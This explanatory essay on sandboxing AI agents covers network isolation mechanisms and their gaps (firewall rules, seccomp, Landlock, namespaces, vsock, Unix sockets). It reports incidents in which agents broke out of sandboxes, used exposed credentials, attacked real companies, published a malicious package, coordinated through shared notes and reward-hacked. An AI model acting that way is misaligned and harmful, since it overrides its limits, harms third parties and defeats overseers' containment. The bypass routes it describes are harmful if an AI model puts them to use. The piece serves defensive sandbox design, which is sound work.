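# Can a sandbox make an AI agent unable to perceive a network?

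## What it means to be unable to perceive a network

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes a request, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. Engineers call the program the harness and each request a tool call. The tool is often a shell, which lets the agent run almost any command a person could type, including some that reach the internet. Builders therefore tend to run the commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can read, change and contact.

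According to *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), an account of how OpenAI hosts agents, open internet access can expose information to outside websites, lead an agent to touch other people's systems by accident, and make credential leaks harder to guard against. Agents in training or testing may also find the answers online. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) cites an audit of 731 agent runs in which a language model judge attributed 57% of the reward hacks (high scores without the intended work) to agents copying the finished fix from the public web.

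A builder can tell the agent not to use the network, filter its network traffic, or run it in an environment without a network. Whether any of these makes the agent unable to perceive a network depends on what perceiving can mean for a system that receives only what its harness sends it.

### One command, there and back

When a user asks an agent to install a Python package with pip, the standard installer, the harness first assembles a prompt. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this prompt contains the tool definitions, a message describing the sandbox's file permissions and network access, and another message giving the current folder and type of shell. The model then generates text that includes a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the command to run with it in a fixed form the harness recognises. Nothing has been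 installed yet. The harness runs the command inside the sandbox, adds its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the full prompt to the model again. The loop continues until the model's reply contains no tool calls.

The model never runs anything itself or receives the code behind a tool. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it receives only the tool's schema (its declared name and inputs) and the result. Even the result may be incomplete. On OpenAI's hosted platform, the model sets a cap on each command's output. If the output exceeds the cap, the platform keeps the beginning and the end and marks the gap, so an error in the middle of a long log may never reach the model.

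Bottazzi and Park (2026) point out in *Security awareness in LLM agents* that the computation that produces a model's reply is identical on an ordinary server and a sealed one, so the model can get any evidence about its surroundings only through its context window, the text it works from. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) write in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that the harness regulates what enters the agent's "perceptual field", which is close to literally true for networks.

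The model and the commands it issues usually run on different machines. Codex sends each prompt over HTTP to the server that hosts the model, and the sandbox confines only the commands. An agent whose sandbox has no network may therefore depend on a network for every word it produces, with no sign of that traffic in the prompt. Codex sandboxes only its own shell tool, so tools from other suppliers run outside the sandbox.

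### What the command meets inside the sandbox

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware, and every other program must go through it to get files, memory or network access. To contact another machine, a program requests a socket, which is one end of a connection and can be read and written much like a file. The kernel sends the data out through a network interface, either a physical device such as a network card or a virtual one that software provides. The program usually needs a name lookup first, to turn the server's name into a numeric address. The lookup normally uses the network too, so an install command can fail at this step, before it tries to reach the package server.

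A container is a group of processes that the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine. The group has its own files and, through a Linux feature called a network namespace, its own network interfaces or none. Containers on one machine share that machine's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and runs its own kernel, and a microVM is a small virtual machine that serves a single job. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes containers as the most common sandbox for agent code and reports that microVMs from E2B, a cloud sandbox service, start in under 200 milliseconds. Containers and virtual machines can both run with or without a network. The choice between them mostly determines how hard it is for a program to break out, not what it can contact while it stays inside.

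### Three senses of "perceive"

An agent can be in contact with a network, find evidence of one, or know in general that networks exist. People who claim that an agent "cannot see the network" often mean only that it has no contact with the network, but let listeners assume that it also cannot find evidence of one and does not know that networks exist.

Contact with a network means sending data to it or receiving data from it. A sandbox can prevent contact if its builder finds and blocks every path, including those that bypass the network interface.

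Evidence of a network is anything in the model's text that points to one, such as a refusal message, a setting that names a proxy, or an install script with a server's address in it. A sandbox can reduce this evidence. *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which placed agents in a simulated world, reports that in early runs agents worked out from the surrounding folders that they were subjects of an experiment and began to write notes about what it was testing. The researchers then gave each agent a sandbox with its own view of the files and no network except the link to the simulated world. They say this addressed the problem but give no counts. The agents had inferred an experiment rather than a network, but they relied on the same kind of evidence, which is whatever happens to be on the disk.

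The files an agent has to work on can also be evidence of a network, and no sandbox can hide them. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) used software projects whose required packages were unavailable. In one project, the install script tries to fetch a package from a corporate server that does not answer. An agent that reads the script has evidence of a network, real or supposed, whatever its sandbox contains.

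A sandbox cannot change a model's background knowledge, because that knowledge comes from training and the sandbox contains only the commands the model runs. Some of this knowledge is practical. OpenAI trains its models from GPT-5.2 onwards to propose shell commands, as Xu and colleagues note, and Anthropic trains its models on the exact form of its shell tool. A model trained this way will propose an install command even on a machine with no network, because removing a network interface does not change the model. Only different training could make a model ignorant of networks, and it is hard to see why anyone would want that in a coding agent.

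Since the model has only text to go on, text can also mislead it. Bottazzi and Park had ten models act as a seller's agent negotiating over an invention, and varied the evidence about where the agent ran. Some prompts said it ran in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. In some of these cases a tool confirmed the claim, and in others the tool's check failed. Every claim of protection was false, and the tool's results were faked. A second model scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 to 1. Over 2,000 runs, the average was 0.303 when the prompt denied any protection, 0.445 when it claimed protection without a check, 0.468 when the tool confirmed the claim, and 0.091 when the check failed. All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than after the claim alone. After a passed check, seven disclosed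 more than after the claim alone and three disclosed less.

The study is about secrecy, and it treats openness as a proxy for confidence in the surroundings, an assumption that Bottazzi and Park acknowledge. Still, a sentence in the prompt such as "this machine has no network" presumably works similarly. The model may act on it, and can check it only by running a command and reading the output.

### Four arrangements and one failed download

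In the instructed arrangement, someone tells the agent not to use the network, and nothing else changes. An agent that complies never starts a download, so it never sees one fail, and if it tries anyway, the package arrives. Any download that fails here fails for an ordinary reason, such as a mistyped name or a server that is down, so the failure is not evidence of the rule. The instruction itself is decent evidence that a network exists, because people rarely bother to forbid what is impossible. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) classifies this sort of written guidance as suggestion, not enforcement, because it works only through the model and later text can override it.

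The filtered arrangement gives the agent a route to the network but checks its requests. The check is usually done by an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that compares each request with an allowlist of permitted destinations and makes approved connections on the agent's behalf. The builder decides how a failed download appears to the agent. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026) returns HTTP status 403, the web's standard code for "forbidden", together with the reason, so that tools fail at once instead of hanging. From one such message an agent can infer that a policy exists, that there is probably a network behind it, and that other destinations may be open.

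*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that can instead reject or drop connections the way an ordinary network does. A rejected connection then looks like a server that is not accepting connections, and a dropped one looks like a server that never replies. The agent can infer much less from either, but it loses time waiting. Other traces may still reveal the filter. Beam installs its own certificate authority in the sandbox so that the filter can inspect encrypted requests, and *Arctic-SWE* points out that the model can see the settings that direct programs to a proxy. The model can also change those settings, so *Arctic-SWE* enforces its restrictions at the network layer.

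When the network is removed, the sandbox has no network interface except the loopback, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. The install command will usually fail at the name lookup. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reproduces an error of this kind, a ConnectionError wrapped around the code gaierror −3, from a container whose network it describes only as restricted. On Linux that code means a temporary failure in name resolution, so an agent that takes the wording at face value may well try again, though retrying won't help while the network is removed. The agent could also list the machine's interfaces and find only the loopback, which is much better evidence than the error that this machine has no way out. But the list doesn't show whether the machine next to it is online, and the model's background knowledge makes that rather likely.

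In the separated arrangement, the sandbox also shares no hardware or service with anything that has a connection. From inside, a failed download looks the same as it does in a removed sandbox, down to the error code, so the agent can infer nothing more from it. The differences are all outside the sandbox, where there is no proxy, no package mirror (an internal server with copies of public software) that updates from the internet, no neighbour on the same processor with a connection, and no harness that calls a model over the internet. The last condition is demanding because the model must run on hardware within the sealed group. Codex could in principle meet it, since its users can point it at their own model server.

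A single error is seldom enough to identify its cause. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) describes a task to repair pip in which the researchers had added a configuration line that stops pip from searching the package index. Two runs of GPT-OSS-120B repaired pip and then could not install anything. One run read the configuration, removed the line and installed the package. The other blamed the Python version without checking and declared the repair complete. Two runs are little evidence of how often this happens, but they do show that a vague error can hide the deliberate restriction and also send the agent looking for faults that do not exist. Unless the goal is to hide the network, the explicit refusal in *Avalon-M1* looks like the better design.

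### "Cannot" and "should not"

The difference between forbidding a network and providing none has a long history in computer security. In the 1960s, designers of time-sharing machines proposed that the system keep a list for each running computation of the resources it could use, with everything else out of reach. Each entry on such a list is a capability, which both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) contrasts this with the more familiar design, in which each resource carries a list of who may use it. Under that design, a program can name any resource, and the system then checks whether the request is allowed. The paper calls this kind of power ambient authority, "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compares it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself for any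 visitor judged worthy.

On an ordinary computer, any program can name any server in the world and ask to connect to it. A filter still lets programs make these requests but checks them against rules, so its protection depends on those rules, which are hard to get right. *Avalon-M1* warns that a policy has to fit the task as well as the host, because a permitted package registry can itself contain the answer. Without a network interface, there are no outside requests to check. A program can then use only what someone has given it, such as an open socket to one service, and can't open others. Miller and colleagues consider the handles Unix programs use for open files and sockets to be nearly capabilities.

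Their treatment of confinement also gives a clear definition of separation. Suppose a program, Alice, wants to give another program, Bob, access to a resource, Carol. In the capability systems they defend, Alice can do this only if she already has access to both, so passing on access can't connect two things that had no path between them. If each program and resource is drawn as a point and each access as a line, a group is confined when no line leaves it. A sandbox whose network interface has been removed fails this test. It still has a line to the harness, which starts its commands and collects their output, and the harness usually has lines to the model's server and to other tools. Separation would require removing every line out of the sandbox, not just the network interface. The test also assumes that influence travels only along the drawn lines, but a processor shared by two sandboxes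 can carry signals between them that the drawing omits.

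## What telling the agent not to use the network achieves

Telling an agent not to use the network leaves the sandbox's outside connections in place and changes only how often the agent tries to use them. A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, and the probability of each possible next piece depends on the text so far. Adding "do not use the network" to that text makes a download command less likely and a search through local files more likely. The probability of a download seldom falls to zero, and if the model writes the command, the harness runs it.

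Other text in the prompt also changes what the agent is likely to do, sometimes in the opposite direction. In July 2026, OpenAI described an agent that it had told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent was working on a public project whose instructions told contributors to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. As the newsletter thezvi relays it, the agent followed the project's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posting to GitHub. Earlier models had found no weakness and had given up on that step, so apparently it was the sandbox that had stopped them, not the instruction.

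OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) links unwanted actions to persistence, because a model that works for longer has more opportunities to take them. In a passage that generichousewife b quotes on the forum LessWrong, the company also reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them for this helped. A harness can also repeat the instruction not to use the network from time to time, which adds a few words to the prompt.

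### A hundredfold reduction

The best-known figure for what a prompt can do comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox that the company had built to have no internet access and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find a weakness in software and build a working attack on it. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards its customers' agents have, to measure the models' full ability.

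Afterwards, OpenAI built a new evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a reduction of "over 100x" with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. (A system prompt is the standing text that an operator places before the user's request.) In its longer technical report, OpenAI also reports a drop to under one percent of the baseline with Codex's harness and system prompt. It calls these experiments preliminary and says the baseline used the shorter, generic prompts it gives to research models under evaluation.

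OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so these figures don't show how much the prompt contributed. A harness determines which tools the model has, how much output comes back and when a run ends, and any of these could affect what an agent does when it is stuck. To separate the effects, OpenAI would also have to test the new prompt in the old harness and the old prompt in the new harness. If the harness caused most of the hundredfold reduction, a builder who copies only the prompt will get a much smaller one.

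The Codex prompt also encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions in general, which is different from a ban on using the network. OpenAI designed, ran and reported the evaluation itself, when it had good reason to reassure customers. It writes that the rate "can" drop this far, so the rate may drop less elsewhere. A careful prompt plausibly helps a great deal, but the factor of 100 is better read as the top of a range.

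There is a little evidence about the effect of explicit wording alone. According to the software vendor MindStudio, researchers rewrote the rules of a simulated exercise to forbid out-of-scope actions more explicitly, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, still went out of scope in 2 of 500 runs. This account is second-hand, but a low, nonzero rate such as 0.4% is about what one would expect from a good instruction.

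### The same instruction over ten thousand runs

Whether a low rate is low enough depends on the number of runs. Let p be the probability that a single run contains at least one forbidden attempt. If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs contain no forbidden attempt is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose, as an invented baseline to show the arithmetic, that 1% of runs contain an attempt without the prompt. A hundredfold cut lowers that to 0.01%. Over 10,000 runs, the probability of at least one attempt is then 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. On average, one run would contain an attempt, compared with 100 without the prompt. That reduction helps a lot if each attempt does a small amount of separate damage, but not much if a single attempt is enough to leak a secret. To bring the probability over 10,000 runs down to 1%, the rate per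 run would have to be about one in a million, which is 10,000 times lower than the baseline.

Ten thousand runs is not many for an AI company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, six of which ended in unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. That is about 1 run in 23,500, less than half the rate in the example.

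The formula assumes that runs are independent, but real runs of one model under one prompt are not. If a package server breaks for a day, every agent that needs it may start looking for another route, so many attempts happen at once. The average can still be one attempt per 10,000 runs, but the probability of seeing at least one in 10,000 runs falls below 63%. OpenAI's agents also left one another notes on a package service they shared, so a discovery in one run made attempts in later runs more likely. The calculation is still a fair guide to scale. When an instruction is the only safeguard, it also gives roughly the rate of successful downloads, because nothing blocks an attempt.

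Newer models may need less prompting. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Later that month AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A builder therefore can't assume that a rate measured on one kind of task will hold for another.

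### When the task itself points outside

A prompt may forbid network use while also setting a task that requires it. On 8 May 2026, during a training run, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete. The task referred to several Google Drive links, which the agent could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent reasoned at length about how to proceed, then tried unsuccessfully to reach the outside through the internal package service, one of the few tools it had.

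Four days later another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its environment. It reasoned that an agent somewhere else might have the file and left a note on the package service asking for it. On 13 May a third agent, which had internet access through a controlled service, needed the same file. After several searches it guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and looked there, using a login credential that someone else had exposed publicly.

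A dead link is more specific evidence than a model's background knowledge of the internet. It indicates that a particular missing file exists outside the sandbox, and that whoever set the task thought the agent would need it. An agent that reads both "no internet access" and a Google Drive address has contradictory information about its situation. It can stop, ask, invent the contents of the file, or look for a way to get it. The corporate server in the install script, described earlier, puts an agent in the same position.

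OpenAI's figures on ExploitGym suggest that it matters a lot whether a task is hopeless. Despite many attempts, no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700.

An unsolved task may still be solvable, though ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of theirs might not be. The comparison also doesn't separate difficulty from effort, since agents work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning joined the board more often. The agents' beliefs about grading mattered too, because most already had the right answer by cheating but kept working after reading in public documents that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader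 made no such check, and the extra work did not raise their scores.

Making tasks solvable doesn't entirely remove the problem. AISI had an incident of its own in July 2026, in a test that it had deliberately made hard and that misconfigurations sometimes made harder. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes the institute's view that near-impossible tasks push models towards "more transgressive" problem-solving. The institute added that this did not fully explain the incident, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

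### Writing a task that needs nothing from outside

An agent without a network can draw on the prompt, the files, the installed software and what the model learned in training. A task is self-contained if at least one solution uses nothing else. To check this, a builder can start by listing every web address, server name, package and file mentioned in the prompt, scripts and tests, then working out which ones a solution needs. An address that appears only in a licence notice can stay. The linked documents in the spreadsheet task were needed, and OpenAI could have put copies beside the spreadsheet. Anything the builder adds may depend on other things, as when a package requires three others, so the builder has to repeat the check until nothing new turns up.

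Reading the task will miss some needs for the network, such as a program that downloads its data the first time it runs. The builder should also run a known solution from start to finish, including the tests that grade it, in the same sandbox with the network off. If that works, there is at least one way to complete the task without the network. The agent may try another way that needs a library that isn't installed, so it helps to list the installed packages in the prompt.

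This doesn't work for a task with no known solution, which includes much research and some security testing. There the agent needs an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI now writes that agents should ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is corrupted, broken or impossible, and it is extending the use of graders that reward them for doing so. The prompt can also let the agent finish early if it names what is missing. An agent might use this exit to avoid a task that is merely hard, but that is easier to catch when it has to name the missing item, because the builder can check whether the item was really missing and needed.

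A training run uses so many tasks that some will be broken. OpenAI says unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it difficult to ensure that every problem is solvable as intended. But a builder can compile a list like OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks from past results with almost no effort, and then inspect those tasks or set them aside before running them again.

### When the prompt is wrong about the network

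The opposite mistake is to tell an agent that it has no network when it has one. Anthropic's July 2026 account describes this happening in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of secret text (the flag). Anthropic told its Claude models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Irregular, a company that works with Anthropic on evaluations, ran the environment, and because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, its machines had live internet access. Neither company knew this until Anthropic reviewed its records in late July. The earliest incident dated from April.

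In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name on the internet. It attacked that company and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it came to recognise that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on the public Python registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that this would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities that vouched for its connections and because the year on the machines was 2026. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then realised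 that the system was real and stopped.

When an agent gets an answer from a server that looks like a real company's, the odds that the server is real equal the odds before the answer arrived, multiplied by how many times more likely such an answer is on the internet than in a simulation. Simulations commonly include realistic details, so that factor is close to 1 and the answer changes the odds little. The earlier odds come mostly from the prompt, and the false statement in Anthropic's prompt did its damage by lowering them. It had told the model that nothing it could reach was real. Mythos 5's clue about certificates was weak for a similar reason, since a filter such as Beam's also puts an unfamiliar certificate authority into a sandbox.

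OpenAI (2026) reported the same mismatch with its own models at Irregular. They too had been told they had no internet access, a fictional target again shared its name with a real site, and a model broke into that site. Because models from two companies failed in the same way in the same environment, the environment is more likely to be the common cause. Anthropic also considers its incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an interest in that reading, and Opus 4.7's four runs are evidence against it, because the model continued after working out the truth.

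Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. Nobody has tested this, and AISI's incident gives some reason for doubt. AISI had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, and its prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope. AISI did not tell the agents how they were allowed to use the open internet, which it identifies as a possible contributing cause. AISI says the exercise covered seven models and 122 runs, and OpenAI counts 19 events. Two of them involved GPT-5.6 Sol, whose actions included registering accounts with outside services.

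A builder can have the harness write the prompt's sentence about network access, like the one in Codex's prompt, from the same setting that creates the sandbox. Then nobody has to remember to update the sentence to keep it from being false. This wouldn't have been enough at Irregular, where the machines did not match what both companies believed about them. So the harness should also try to connect to the outside before the agent starts, and not start the agent if the result contradicts the prompt.

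### When an instruction is enough

Telling an agent not to use the network is enough when the builder can tolerate an occasional breach. A developer who wants an agent to use the library already on her laptop, and not download a newer one, loses a few minutes if it disobeys. If she approves each command, she'll probably notice. If the agent tried to use the network in 0.01% of runs, a hypothetical rate, there would be about a 2% chance of at least one attempt in 200 runs, which is acceptable when the result is an unwanted download.

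Telling the agent not to use the network is not enough when a single breach can do the harm, as with secrets or live attack tools, or when the agent gains by disobeying, as in a test whose answers are online. The problem is worst in training, because if ignoring an instruction earns reward, the model learns to ignore it. OpenAI found that agents sometimes earned rewards for getting into parts of their environment they weren't supposed to access, and that this behaviour increased over one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

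Telling the agent that it has no network is useful even after the network has been removed. OpenAI reports that its models probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty. A sandbox with no network and no explanation looks the same to an agent, which may keep retrying a failed download and then start examining whatever services remain. A few sentences can prevent much of this: "This machine has no network connection. Everything you need is in the project folder. You cannot open the links in these files and do not need to. If something is missing, name it and stop."

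Those sentences describe the machine, so if the isolation fails they become false, as Anthropic's did. A rule such as "contact no system except the ones listed here" still applies when the isolation fails, although the agent can disobey it. A careful prompt therefore includes both the rule and the description.

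## Taking the network away from the machine

The statement "this machine has no network connection" in an agent's prompt is true only if someone has disconnected the machine. A builder can discard the traffic, stop programs from opening connections, remove the network interface, or use hardware that never had one. These measures are listed from weakest to strongest, by how much a program would have to defeat to get the network back. The builder should plan for a program that already controls everything inside the sandbox and runs as root, the administrator account on Linux. Many agents have root from the start because they need it to install software.

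### Discarding the traffic

A firewall rule makes the kernel discard or reject certain packets, the small units of data a network carries. The network card, its address and the route to the outside all remain, so a program that lists the machine's interfaces finds nothing unusual. If the rule discards packets, a name lookup or connection attempt waits until it times out, whereas a rejected attempt fails at once, often with "Connection refused".

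Linux keeps separate firewall rules for each network namespace, and a program with the privilege to manage a namespace's network can delete the rules in it. Root inside the sandbox can therefore delete the rules in the sandbox's own namespace, unless the builder has taken that privilege away. It can't delete rules on the host, the machine that runs the sandbox.

tsk, an open-source tool that runs coding agents in containers, uses no firewall rules in the agent's container. It gives each agent a Docker network of the "internal" type, which has no route to the internet, and connects only a proxy to it. Its developers argue that even root can't create a route that doesn't exist. They add that a mistake in this design leaves the agent with no connection, while a mistake in firewall rules can leave it with a full one. The point about mistakes holds up better than the one about routes, because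 Docker itself uses firewall rules on the host to seal internal networks, and services on the host can remain reachable from them.

### Refusing to open connections

Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls. Seccomp, Linux's filter for these calls, checks each call a process makes against a list of rules. The filter can read only the numbers passed with the call. When a program creates a socket, one of those numbers gives the kind of socket, so a filter can refuse internet sockets and still allow Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. It can't allow some destinations and block others, because the address is in the program's memory, which the filter can't read.

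The launcher attaches the filter before the agent's command starts. Neither the command nor any program it starts can remove the filter, even as root. Opening an internet socket then fails, usually with "Operation not permitted". The network card is still there and listed by name in the kernel's status files. An agent that finds a card but can't open a socket has good evidence that somebody restricted it on purpose.

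A filter covers only the calls its author thought of. Linux programs can also use io_uring to queue operations in shared memory, and seccomp doesn't check those operations one by one, so a filter meant to remove the network should block io_uring too. METR's *Isolation Levels*, a guide to the sandboxes in which the non-profit tests AI models, lists io_uring among the features that fail in its strictest virtual machines.

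Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program without root give up rights for itself and everything it starts. The program can add restrictions later but can't lift any. Landlock's network rules apply to ports, the numbers that distinguish services on one machine. To block every port, a builder restricts port use and allows no exceptions.

These rules don't cover every protocol. Linux 6.7 added rules for TCP, which carries most web traffic, according to Phoronix's *Landlock Access Controls Extended To Networking With Linux 6.7*. Linux 7.2 added them for UDP, which carries most name lookups, according to Cervesato (2026), in *[PATCH v2] landlock08*. On Linux 7.1, a program under Landlock may therefore look up a name and then get "Permission denied" when it tries to connect over TCP.

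The feature's official documentation, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), lists SCTP, MPTCP and SMC as further protocols that the TCP rules do not restrict. An earlier version of Landlock restricted them by accident, which the developers fixed as a bug. A proposal from November 2025, *[RFC PATCH v4 01/19] landlock*, would let Landlock block sockets of any protocol, and gives systems that need no network as one use. The documentation of October 2026 still has no such rule. A builder who wants no network at all should combine Landlock with a seccomp filter or an empty namespace.

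Salaün also recommends that programs check which rights the kernel supports and drop the rest from their rules. That makes sense for an application that has to run on many kernel versions, but a network sandbox that does this blocks UDP on Linux 7.2 and silently allows it on 7.1. The sandbox should therefore refuse to start on the older kernel.

### Removing the interface

A new network namespace contains one interface, the loopback, which is off until a program turns it on. A process that starts there has no network card, address or route, so connections fail at once with "Network is unreachable". Root can create more virtual interfaces inside the namespace, but they can't reach the outside unless a privileged process on the host attaches the other end of the link.

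A program with full administrator rights over the host could join the host's namespace, so the launcher has to drop those rights. tsk drops the rights to change network settings, open raw sockets, perform namespace operations and trace other processes. Versions of Landlock newer than the one in Linux 7.2 can also prevent a program from creating or joining namespaces.

Docker's network mode "none" creates the same empty namespace with the loopback on, and the container adds separate files and fewer privileges. The same setting can be weaker elsewhere. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that under Docker, the line `network_mode: none` removes the container's interface. On Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, METR's test system, Hawk, turns that line into a policy that blocks all traffic. The container there presumably keeps its interface. A task tested on a laptop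 and then run on a cluster would therefore go from a removed network to a filtered one with the same configuration.

Containers share the host's kernel, which enforces every measure described so far. AWS Labs notes in its guide to agent sandboxes that namespaces and seccomp do not protect against an attack on that kernel. Code that takes over the kernel gains access to the host's network.

A microVM has its own kernel, and its virtual hardware is supplied by a program on the host called the hypervisor. If the hypervisor supplies no network card, neither root in the microVM nor code that has taken over its kernel can add one. Either would first have to break out of the virtual machine, which is "a materially stronger boundary" than a container, according to the University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*.

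Many microVMs for agents do have a network, however. The interactive ones in Dreadnode's *Sandbox isolation and network access*, for example, can reach public services. Microsoft's *Network and Isolation* documents a sandbox library that runs virtual machines with QEMU, a widely used hypervisor. For a machine without a network, the library passes QEMU the option `-nic none`. By default, it supplies a network card and adds `restrict=on`, and this default differs from full access only in that setting. Builders who write their own QEMU command also need `-nic none`, because QEMU adds a network card if the command doesn't mention one.

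A physical machine without network hardware needs no software to keep it off the network. Someone has to leave out the network card, the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios and, on a server, the management controller, a small second computer on the mainboard that usually has its own network port. Code can't add the missing hardware, but a person can plug in a USB adapter, so the protection depends on who has physical access to the machine.

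The table assumes that the agent's code runs as root inside the sandbox and has no special rights over the host.

| Measure | What it removes | What enforces it | Can the agent's code undo it? | Interfaces a program finds | Name lookup | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule | Matching packets | Packet filter in the kernel | Yes, if the rule is inside the sandbox and the code may manage its network; no, if it is on the host | The usual ones | Times out or fails, unless the rule permits it | Times out, or "Connection refused" |
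| Seccomp filter | The ability to open internet sockets | Kernel, at each system call | No | The usual ones, though listing tools may fail | Fails at once | "Operation not permitted" |
| Landlock rules | Use of TCP ports, and of UDP ports from Linux 7.2 | Kernel | No | The usual ones | Fails from Linux 7.2; may work before | "Permission denied" |
| Empty network namespace | Every interface but the loopback | Kernel | Only with help from outside | Loopback, off at first | "Temporary failure in name resolution" | "Network is unreachable" |
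| Container with network "none" | The same, plus the host's files and some privileges | Kernel, as the container software sets it up | Only with help from outside | Loopback | The same | The same |
| MicroVM with no card | The virtual network card | Hypervisor on the host | Only by breaking out of the virtual machine | Loopback | The same | The same |
| Physical machine with no network hardware | Card, cable and radios | The hardware, and whoever guards it | No | Loopback | The same | The same |

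### What an empty namespace leaves open

A network namespace controls network interfaces, but some connections don't go through an interface. Many Unix sockets have a file name, and the kernel finds them through the file system. An agent that can open the file can talk to the program listening there, and that program may be online. For example, many Linux systems run a local service that looks up host names for other programs and takes requests through such a file. Docker's control socket is more dangerous, because any program that can use it can start containers on the host with any settings. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that mounting this socket in a container would give an agent full access to the user's environment.

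The simplest fix is to leave these files out of the sandbox. A container does this by default, but a bare network namespace does not. If the sandbox has to share the host's files, Landlock can block connections to Unix sockets created by programs outside the sandbox while still allowing connections to those created inside it. *[PATCH v7 00/11] landlock*, which proposed this feature, calls its absence a "surprising gap" because a sandboxed program could escape through a service that runs commands for its clients. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*, submitted the feature for Linux 7.1.

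Some agent sandboxes control all Unix sockets with a single setting, such as `allow_all_unix_sockets` in GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*. Unix sockets can have abstract names with no file behind them. An empty network namespace hides the host's abstract sockets, but a sandbox that stays in the host's namespace needs a separate Landlock setting to block them.

A socket that was already open keeps working after its owner enters an empty namespace, because it still belongs to the old one. A launcher can also accidentally pass its own open connections to the agent's command. Seccomp doesn't stop either if it only refuses new sockets, so the launcher has to close everything except the command's input and output streams before starting the command. Linux's `close_range` system call can do this, and the close-on-exec flag closes a socket whenever its owner starts a new program. Python's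 `subprocess` module closes extra connections by default. A program outside can also hand an open socket to a program inside through a Unix socket, which is another reason to block Unix sockets.

Virtual machines can also reach a network through host-to-guest sockets, which Linux calls vsock. These connect a virtual machine to its host without a network card. Sandbox makers use them to send commands in and bring results out, but they can carry any traffic. airlock, a tool for running programs in a virtual machine, gives that machine no network interfaces. Its traffic goes through a vsock channel to the host, which forwards whatever the user's policy allows. An agent there could list the interfaces, find only the loopback and still download a package. A sandbox with no network interface may therefore still have network access.

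If the harness doesn't need vsock, the builder can leave the device out of the virtual machine's configuration. Otherwise, a seccomp filter on the agent's commands can block vsock sockets, as METR's does. METR notes that the filter is weaker in virtual machines that run old 32-bit programs, so a builder should leave 32-bit support off unless a task needs it.

Because each measure misses something, sandboxes often combine several. For example, NVIDIA uses both network namespaces and seccomp filters in the platform that its agent sandbox, NemoClaw, runs on.

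### Hawk's sandboxes without a network card

Hawk has two isolation levels, standard and strict. Under standard isolation, the task decides what its sandbox may reach, while under strict isolation the person who sets up the evaluation decides. If they allow no internet access, a task that requests it does not start. If they list specific hosts, their list replaces the task's own, and the only sign that a host is missing from it is a failed connection inside the sandbox. Many strict sandboxes run on Nitro, Amazon's hypervisor, with a microVM for each part of the task. Unless the operator has changed the default, a strict Nitro sandbox that uses no network has no network card.

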